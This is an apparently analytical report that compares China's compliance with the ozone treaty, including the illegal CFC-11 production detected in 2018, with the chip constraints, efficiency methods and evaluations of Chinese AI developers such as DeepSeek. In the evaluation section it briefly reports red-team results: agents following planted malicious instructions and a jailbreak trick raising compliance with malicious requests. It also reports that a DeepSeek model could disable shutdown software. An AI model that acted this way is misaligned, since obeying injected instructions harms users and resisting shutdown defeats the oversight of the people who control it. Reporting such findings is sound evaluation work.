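On 1 July 2007 China closed five of its six remaining CFC plants, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. UNEP expected annual production to fall to about 550 tonnes, 1% of the peak, all of it for inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. The World Bank counts all six plants as closed on that date, but its project data list an exception for production that the treaty permitted as an essential use. SEPA banned all other production from the same day and gave companies until 15 August to demolish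 their equipment, according to China Dialogue's *China to ban CFCs*. By the time the Bank's project ended in 2013, inhaler makers were using up stockpiled CFCs.

### The same method for HCFCs

In April 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China to stop making HCFCs by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* gives the maximum payment as $385 million, while UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives $380 million. China made 92% of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, so those countries could not meet their common limits without China. Other developing countries used nearly half of China's output, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013). Cutting that output would help them reduce their own consumption.

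The Fund again tied payment to results. It promised $95 million for the first four years and would verify China's progress before awarding more. It would deduct any interest China earned on the money from later payments. The new agreement also covered idle plants, which firms could otherwise have restarted as others closed. A plant that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use that the treaty does not limit.

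The International Institute of Refrigeration's *China announces HCFC shutdown* reports that China made 445,000 tonnes of HCFCs for controlled uses in 2010. The full payment was therefore up to $865 per tonne, less than a third of the price for CFCs. But the Chinese government's conversion implies that a tonne of its HCFCs does only about 7% as much damage to ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. For the same protection of the ozone layer, the Fund agreed to pay roughly four times as much as it had for CFCs. HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the donors were paying partly for the benefit to the climate.

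The first stage aimed to cut 47,000 tonnes by 2015, at about $2,000 per tonne. That left China an average of about $730 for each remaining tonne.

In 2013, when the treaty required only a freeze, China's HCFC production was 8.38% below its 2009–10 average, and a vice minister credited the quota system. The government's plan for 2025–2030 still uses quota licences and, according to the trade publication Refindustry, requires cuts in HCFC production of 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030.

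Quotas can still leave a surplus. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculates in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that reported HCFC production in developing countries exceeded reported consumption by 19,976 weighted tonnes between 2014 and 2024, enough to supply 1.7 years of consumption at the 2025 limit. The figure covers every Article 5 country, though China makes most of the HCFCs. The surplus matters even if no one broke a quota, because stockpiled chemicals can undermine later limits on use.

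### Do the payments reward building plants?

Paying factories to close can encourage people to build more of them. The number of Chinese CFC factories rose considerably between the first calls for a fund and the 1999 agreement, so some of the money probably went to plants built after the bargaining started. There is little evidence that their owners built them for the compensation. Demand for CFCs was growing quickly, and nobody knew how much compensation they would get until 1999.

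After that, the agreement itself discouraged new CFC plants, because the $150 million was a fixed sum and another factory would have brought China no extra money. But a fixed sum for one chemical doesn't discourage plants that make the next one. A company that had seen the Fund pay to close CFC plants could reasonably have expected it to pay to close HCFC plants too.

The danger was clearer with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making one HCFC. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme for trading carbon credits, factories could earn so much from destroying HFC-23 that they had a reason to produce more of it. China's later programme paid less and accepted only plants completed before it began, according to Inside Climate News (2021). According to UN documents, it eliminated 98% of HFC-23 emissions at eleven producers. Yet almost 16,000 tonnes were entering the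 atmosphere worldwide each year, and experts thought much of it probably came from China. Limiting payment to existing plants appears to reduce the incentive to build new ones, but regulators must then rely on ordinary enforcement for plants outside the programme.

### What happens when the money stops?

A country that complies because donors pay it to may stop complying when the payments stop, and donors often paid late. By November 1999 they were $124 million behind on their pledges for 1991–98, about an eighth of the total, just as the Fund was taking on ten-year commitments to China and India.

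The sector plans dealt with part of this problem. Demolishing the equipment made it harder to restart a plant after the last payment, and the quota system remained in force without the Fund's help. Quotas can increase licensed producers' income, because scarcity raises prices, but higher prices also reward anyone who produces without a licence. According to CHEAA, the appliance makers' trade association, prices of HFCs, which replaced many HCFCs, rose steadily in 2024 and 2025 as quotas tightened supply. It says the government raised the 2026 quota to relieve appliance makers.

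In February 2015 the World Bank's independent evaluators rated the risk to the results of its main ozone project in China as "negligible to low". Illegal producers were probably already making CFC-11 again. When the emissions became public in 2018, Japan questioned whether it could keep supporting the Fund at the same level.

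## Illegal CFC-11 production in China, found in 2018

The decline of CFC-11 in the air slowed by about half after 2012, when it should have been speeding up. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the remaining emissions were supposed to be leaking slowly from old foam and cooling equipment. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. They concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again. The increase was the first sustained rise in emissions of any major CFC since controls began.

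### Calculating emissions from air samples

Nobody can measure the world's CFC-11 emissions directly. Montzka's team, led from NOAA, measured the gas at twelve remote sites and worked backwards from its concentration. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a small, fairly steady share of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the total in the air falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference:

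emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 averaged about 247 parts per trillion. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so the air held about 5.9 million tonnes. The team assumed that the gas lasts 57.5 years on average, which means that sunlight destroys about 1/57.5 of it each year. The concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 50,000 tonnes.

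5.9 million ÷ 57.5 ≈ 103,000 tonnes destroyed a year

103,000 − 50,000 = 53,000 tonnes emitted a year

The team's own model, which treats the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere as three connected boxes, put CFC-11 emissions at 54,000 tonnes. Its estimate rose to 67,000 tonnes for 2014–16 because the concentration was falling more slowly, even though sunlight was destroying nearly as much of the gas as before.

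This calculation assumes that the stratosphere destroyed CFC-11 at its usual rate. If it had destroyed less, the decline would have slowed without any new emissions. The team therefore compared concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most CFC-11 comes from the north and takes about a year to mix across the equator, so extra emissions widen the gap between them. The gap had grown by 50%, but it did not grow in simulations that held emissions constant after 2012. The simulations also suggested that changes in the winds had caused part of the slowdown, and that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half the team's estimate.

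Old foam was the other possible source. The world's foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and demolishing buildings releases some of it. But to explain the measurements, it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. The case for new production was strong, but at this stage it depended on ruling out other sources.

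### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

The first clue to where the emissions came from was in air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also tended to have more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Hawaii is too far from Asia for the samples to show which country was responsible.

Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2019) used two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Plumes of pollution from the mainland regularly pass over both, and the CFC-11 spikes in those plumes grew after 2012. As the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth, they then used weather data to simulate how the plumes travelled and looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the measurements.

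They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for 40–60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody has located the source of the rest. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no sign of it, but few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia. Some of it may also have come from parts of China too far west for the two stations to detect.

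### The foam makers

To find users of CFC-11, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) covertly contacted 25 companies that made foam or its ingredients in 2018, according to the trade publication Global Insulation. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, used CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

Foam makers used CFC-11 mainly because it cost less. They need a blowing agent, a chemical that forms the bubbles, and the legal choice for many was HCFC-141b. According to Yang, EIA suggested that HCFC-141b had become scarcer and more expensive because China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and the treaty's limits on HCFCs began to apply in 2013. If EIA was right, enforcing the HCFC limits made it more profitable to break the CFC ban.

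One company told EIA that HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne than CFC-11, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan. A company that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year would have saved 100,000 yuan, twenty times the minimum fine, although it risked having its goods confiscated. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory in Shandong, told the New York Times that his business had chosen CFC-11 to survive because it was cheaper (Construction Links).

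Some of the companies had ways of avoiding inspectors. One kept a stock of the legal chemical to show them. A manager at another said local officials phoned before inspections and told him to shut the factory, and his workers then hid. Others described suppliers who often moved their equipment, and one thought the suppliers were in Inner Mongolia.

EIA had strong evidence that companies were using CFC-11, but weaker evidence of how many. Its claim that most of the industry used it came largely from traders and managers, who may have exaggerated to reassure a possible customer. That November, EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reported that laboratory tests had confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies had supplied. But EIA's estimate of China's emissions, 10,300–12,200 tonnes a year, was well above the 7,000-tonne rise that Rigby's team found in eastern China. Either EIA's estimate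 was too high or much of the gas came from other provinces.

### Beijing's response

EIA handed out its report in July 2018 at a meeting of the treaty's members in Vienna. The Chinese delegation praised the scientific study but called EIA's accusations baseless, saying they relied on uncorroborated information from social media. Chinese officials had followed up on all 19 companies that EIA had reported to them. They had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one and were still investigating the other nine, which EIA had reported only five days before the meeting began.

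The government then widened its search, and between August and October its inspectors checked 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, as well as two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of it. In November the country told the other members that it had an "extremely weak" system for monitoring ozone-depleting chemicals. EIA commended China for acting immediately. But when Rigby's team published its results the following year, the environment ministry disputed them, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*.

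Ten companies out of 1,172 is less than 1%, which is hard to reconcile with EIA's account of an industry where most companies used CFC-11. But the news had been public since May, so companies had plenty of time to switch chemicals or hide their stock before inspectors arrived.

The amounts that inspectors seized are even harder to reconcile with the measurements. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that illegal producers worldwide had made 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. This is much more than the rise in emissions because new foam traps most of its CFC-11 and releases it over decades. Seizures are a poor guide to output because they include only what is on site that day, but the gap is still very large. Yang notes that the enforcement campaigns uncovered only three small, underground production sites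 and infers from this that CFC production had not returned on a wide scale. The air measurements make that hard to believe, and inspectors probably never found most of the producers.

### Why the licences missed it

China's quotas and inspections covered about 50 licensed companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals. The illegal producers had no licence to lose, and they sold to small foam makers. EIA estimated that up to 3,500 of these foam makers might have switched to CFC-11. Inspecting them all as closely as the chemical plants would have cost far more. CFC-11 was also difficult to find once suppliers had blended it into the liquid that foam makers buy, because inspectors lacked the equipment and procedures to test the blend.

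Yang adds that regulators had not expected anyone to go back to CFC-11. They had some warning, however. According to China Daily, the authorities dealt with 14 CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes. They may have seen these as isolated crimes.

Beijing had closed its known CFC plants ahead of the treaty's deadline, so the central government probably did not want the trade to continue. Its licences controlled the plants it knew about, but foreign scientists and a campaign group revealed the scale of production elsewhere. The treaty's reporting system did not help because members are expected to report their own non-compliance (EIA, 2021). The scientists could measure the emissions without China's permission because CFC-11 drifts across borders. AI development releases no such gas, so it could not be monitored in this way.

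### The fall in emissions

Emissions fell quickly once the violation was public. Montzka's team found that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes (plus or minus 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China returned to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021). The region accounted for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too.

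Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere was the likely cause. The timing fits reasonably well. The gap between the hemispheres began to narrow around the middle of 2018, when the first study and EIA's report came out, although variable winds make the date uncertain. Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the pandemic disrupted industry in 2020. Some producers may have stopped because of the publicity, before any inspector reached them. Montzka called the episode a major test of the treaty and said the treaty appeared to have passed (CIRES).

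Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 is still in buildings. One research team estimated that by the start of 2020 it had added 90,000–725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11, which will leak out for decades. If production stays low, the effect on ozone should be small, because the extra chlorine would be less than 2.5% of the amount from other gases.

### Reforms since 2018

China ran a second national inspection campaign in 2019, this time with portable detectors, and set up a hotline with rewards for tips. It had been unclear whether the offence of producing without a quota licence applied to chemicals like CFC-11, for which the ministry no longer issued licences. In September 2019 the ministry ruled that the offence covered banned chemicals as well. In 2024 the government raised the penalties substantially and added new offences.

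Regulators now monitor carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFCs, so they can look for illegal production without first finding the plant. China also promised a network of stations to measure ozone-depleting chemicals in the air. In 2024, Yang still described a robust network as something China needed to develop. Such a network would help the government find violations before foreigners do and could help China answer false accusations.

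The treaty's members never formally held China responsible or penalised it. They asked their scientific advisers to identify gaps in global monitoring, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess sites for new stations, less than 0.3% of what the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay to close China's CFC plants. Their other decisions have mostly concerned sharing information about illegal trade, according to EIA (2025).

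Scientists have since detected unexpected emissions of two more chemicals, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, and China is again suspected. Global HFC-23 emissions in 2019 were about eight times the expected amount, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024). Unlike the illegally produced CFC-11, HFC-23 comes from legal factories. Since 2020 the treaty has required countries to destroy it "to the extent practicable", which makes a violation harder to prove than under an outright ban. In 2024 the United States drafted a decision on HFC-23 emissions, China responded with its own draft, and the members agreed on a compromise.

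## DeepSeek: a frontier developer built under export controls

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. Under its founder, Liang Wenfeng, the fund built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US export controls on such chips began in October 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, so it started with far more computing power than most Chinese start-ups. Its researchers were still using A100s for preliminary experiments when they developed their best-known model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

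Nvidia responded to the controls by designing the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 resembles the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Its 64-bit arithmetic is also slower, which matters in scientific computing but hardly at all for language models. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

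DeepSeek trained the two models that made it famous, V3 and R1, on H800 chips. It released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with further training by trial and error, which taught it to work through problems step by step before answering. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, recalls that R1 matched OpenAI's equivalent model and that technology stocks at one point lost $1 trillion in value as investors reconsidered how much money AI required.

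### What the $5.6 million covers

The cost figure that alarmed investors comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and later used the same method for R1.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| H800 chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Chip-hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5,576,000 | $294,000 |

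V3's chip-hours come to about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. The sum is the estimated rent for the processors over those 57 days, although Gordon describes it as their value. At a roughly assumed price of $30,000 per H800, buying the chips would have cost about $61 million.

DeepSeek says that its cost total for V3 covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total therefore also excludes salaries, data collection and the cost of answering users' questions. In the last stage of training, V3 learned partly from the answers of a model in the R1 series, and the total also excludes the cost of making that model.

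R1's total leaves out even more. It covers two training runs and the preparation of some data, but not the training of V3, the model R1 was built on. Adding V3 brings the cost to about $5.9 million. The total also excludes the experiments on A100s, which used a smaller model.

The V3 figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict that a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The prediction relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it can't show how many other chips the company had or how many failed attempts came first.

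### Three ways to save computing power

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas a "dense" model uses all of them. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that always runs. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts in a layer and uses the eight with the highest scores. In total, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, for any one token.

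Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The saving also appears in actual training times. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, as taking about 6 million chip-hours on roughly the same amount of text as V3. That is more than twice V3's total, though Apertus has only about a tenth as many parameters. Although a mixture of experts reduces computation, the chips must still store all 671 billion parameters and send each token to whichever chips hold its experts, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal.

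DeepSeek's second method compresses the model's memory of earlier text. To write each new token, a model looks up stored information about all the tokens before it, and this store grows with the length of the text. V3 keeps a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. It stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while the large Llama model stores 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, the difference is large:

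70 KB × 128,000 ≈ 9 GB

516 KB × 128,000 ≈ 66 GB

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Ignoring the space the model itself takes up, one chip could hold the stores for eight such texts with V3 but only one with Llama. This method mainly makes the model cheaper to run, while the mixture of experts also makes it cheaper to train.

The third method is low-precision arithmetic. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory double the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so engineers rescale each set of numbers to fit, but one very large number can then cause the small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.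 In trials on two smaller models, prediction error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25%.

### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

Gordon makes the usual argument that Chinese developers had too few chips, so they had to find ways to use them better. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has also said that limited computing power led Chinese researchers to develop clever algorithms, though he has an interest in selling them more chips.

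Liang's statements support part of this argument. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He is also a co-author of Zhao and colleagues' paper, which traces several design choices to the H800's slow links. V3 may send a token to experts in at most four machines, each with eight chips, because data moves faster between chips in one machine than between machines. DeepSeek also avoided a common way of splitting calculations across chips during training, because that method needs faster links than the H800 has. According to the paper, the network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

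The history of the methods is the first evidence against this view. Google researchers were building large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before the controls existed, and the French company Mistral, which faced no such controls, released one in 2023. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, although no large open model had used it. Any company that pays for chips has a reason to adopt these methods. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for example, uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, and took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train on unrestricted H100s. However, it came out after V3, so OpenAI may have learned something from DeepSeek.

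The controls almost certainly led DeepSeek to develop the workarounds for slow links between chips, which would have made little sense on an H100. They probably also made DeepSeek work harder on the other methods, but they do not explain why those methods exist. V3 is a weak test of the effect of strict controls, because the H800 did the arithmetic that matters for AI about as fast as the H100 it replaced.

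Neither account shows that the controls failed. A developer with efficient methods can still do more with more chips, and DeepSeek published its methods, so better-supplied American developers can use them too. DeepSeek's own demand for computing power has continued to rise. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of the computation in a training run:

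V3: 37 billion × 14.8 trillion

V4-Pro, its 2026 successor: 49 billion × 33 trillion

By this measure, V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3.

Some American officials and developers dispute that DeepSeek succeeded through efficiency. They allege that it used smuggled Nvidia chips, gained access to other chips through front companies in countries such as Malaysia, and trained its models on answers from American models, a practice known as distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American technology. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. If the allegations are true, DeepSeek's methods explain less of its success, but the savings from those methods do not depend on where the chips came from.

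### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. At that length, it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

Huawei announced on the same day that its Ascend chips fully supported the new models. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, and accounts differ on how much of V4's training used Huawei chips. Gordon reports that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports only that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of Flash, the smaller V4 model, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. DeepSeek's own paper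 describes testing one technique for speeding up communication between chips on both Huawei and Nvidia hardware. Huawei's narrower claim is safer, and it leaves open the possibility that most of the training used Nvidia chips.

Huawei's chips have not ended the shortage. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for Flash. Baptista reports for Reuters that DeepSeek blamed the gap on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected Pro to become much cheaper once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were in place. Pro was already far cheaper than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were priced at $30 and $25. An analyst quoted by Baptista sees real progress towards self-sufficiency, but says that Huawei still trails Nvidia and that developers find it hard to leave Nvidia's software.

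DeepSeek has continued to reduce memory use in its newest model. It released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October, according to its release list. The company says the update finishes tasks faster and gives shorter answers (Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026)). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts the main store of earlier text at 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of what V3 needed. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, which suits agents because they read much more than they write during long tasks.

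### Ties to the Chinese state

DeepSeek is a private company. High-Flyer owned it when V4 came out, and in the autumn of 2026 it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. Neither Tencent nor CATL is a state company. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, cites reports that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai at a valuation of about $74 billion. In April it had been seeking investment at a valuation of $20 billion, reportedly to stop richer rivals from hiring away its researchers.

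The government has still taken a close interest in the company. In early 2025 Liang attended meetings held by Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented V4's support for Huawei chips as a step towards independent Chinese computing. A social media account linked to state television says DeepSeek has registered with the authorities to release its models overseas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). A company that needs permission to operate and has become a national symbol would find it hard to refuse a government request, though none of this shows that officials direct DeepSeek's research.

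American officials treat DeepSeek as a security risk. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered restrictions on the company and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

### Outside evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The first, in September 2025, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The larger differences were in security:

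- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

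Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as proof that American AI dominates. The US government, which produced the evaluation, had a stake in that conclusion, but presentation is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 94% against 8%.

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek estimated three to six months. The gap varied greatly between tests.

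| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

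V4 Pro kept up on well-known public tests and fell behind on the last three, two of which use private tasks. Developers sometimes train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which could explain part of this pattern. V4 may also be weaker at the kinds of work those three tests measure.

To estimate the delay, CAISI gave each model a single ability score based on the tasks it solved. V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good as V4 Pro's. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which guards against selecting ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But it weighted five subjects equally, and two of them, abstract puzzles and hacking, had only one of the nine tests each. Those two tests therefore made up two-fifths of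 V4 Pro's score, and a different choice of subjects would have given a different estimate of the delay.

DeepSeek's models had become cheaper relative to American ones by 2026. In 2025 CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average to use than DeepSeek's. In 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests.

DeepSeek has also paid Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, to assess the version of V4 Pro released in August (Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026)). Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. A Chinese safety group had reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI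 model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

### DeepSeek and a CFC producer of 1991

A Chinese CFC maker in 1991 could survive in the long run only by switching to substitutes, and foreign companies owned most of the technology for making them. DeepSeek entered its industry without a foreign plant or a licence to foreign patents. It could build on published research, and its most important foreign input was Nvidia's chips. When the United States restricted those chips, DeepSeek got more out of the ones it had and began adapting its models to Huawei's chips.

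Nobody has offered DeepSeek or the Chinese government anything, including relief from the chip controls, in return for staying within a limit on AI. The side payment S and the avoided trade loss T in Barrett's condition are therefore both zero, and DeepSeek can reduce the effect of the controls only by working around them. The better its workarounds, the less a later offer of chips would be worth. But the shortage that kept V4-Pro's price up suggests the offer would still be worth a lot.

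The controls also benefit some Chinese companies. Shares in SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day V4 came out, according to Gordon. SMIC and Huawei could lose customers if an agreement let Nvidia back into the Chinese market, whereas China's refrigerator exporters before 1991 stood to gain from an agreement that removed the threat to their trade.

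## Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI: how many developers there are and how far behind

A limit on DeepSeek alone would achieve little, because other Chinese developers make models that are at least as good. In November 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking in October, and Alibaba has far more money than either start-up. The three companies have different owners and get their chips from different places, so the same limit would affect each of them differently.

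### Three kinds of developer

Alibaba can pay for AI out of its shopping and cloud businesses. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It runs China's largest cloud service. Its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips, but Alibaba has still looked for Nvidia chips abroad. According to a New York Times report relayed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Dubach notes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 in July 2026 and intended to release its weights.

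A cap on the capability of new models would probably hurt Alibaba less than it would hurt a start-up. Alibaba could keep renting out computing power for models under the cap, and its shops would still bring in money. American pressure on the company would be more serious, because it has foreign shareholders and sells goods and cloud services abroad.

Moonshot has no other business to fall back on. At the end of 2025 it raised about $500 million, about 1% of Alibaba's spending plan, at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Alibaba had earlier paid roughly $800 million for about a third of the company. Moonshot used this money to build Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranks K3 second on one general index and third on another, and credits Moonshot with applying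 known methods well with far fewer resources than Anthropic and OpenAI have.

*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information's sources, who say that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3. A cap near the level of today's best models would stop Moonshot from improving the only thing it sells. But it would also stop richer rivals from outspending it, so a small company with good engineers might prefer a cap that applied to everyone over an open race.

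Z.AI has closer ties to the state. It grew out of a university, and its shareholders include funds belonging to several city governments. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus showed revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and a loss of almost 3 billion yuan. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the leading Chinese developers bear such losses.

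In January 2025 the United States put Z.AI on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. Z.AI said the decision had no factual basis. It has since partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to Constantin. It also releases models often. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) dates GLM-5 to February 2026, GLM-5.2 to June and GLM-5.3 to August. GLM-5.4 followed in November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

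A threat to withhold American chips would have little force against Z.AI, which has already lost legal access to most of them. Taking it off the Entity List would be a more valuable offer, but hard to get approved in Washington. The House committees' report has an annex on Z.AI and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

### Counting the developers

ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax also belong in the count. ByteDance has the most money of the three and reportedly planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, much of it on AI. It keeps its strongest models closed, so comparisons of open-weight models leave them out. Tencent pays for its Hunyuan models with profits from games and WeChat. MiniMax is a start-up that listed in Hong Kong the day after Z.AI.

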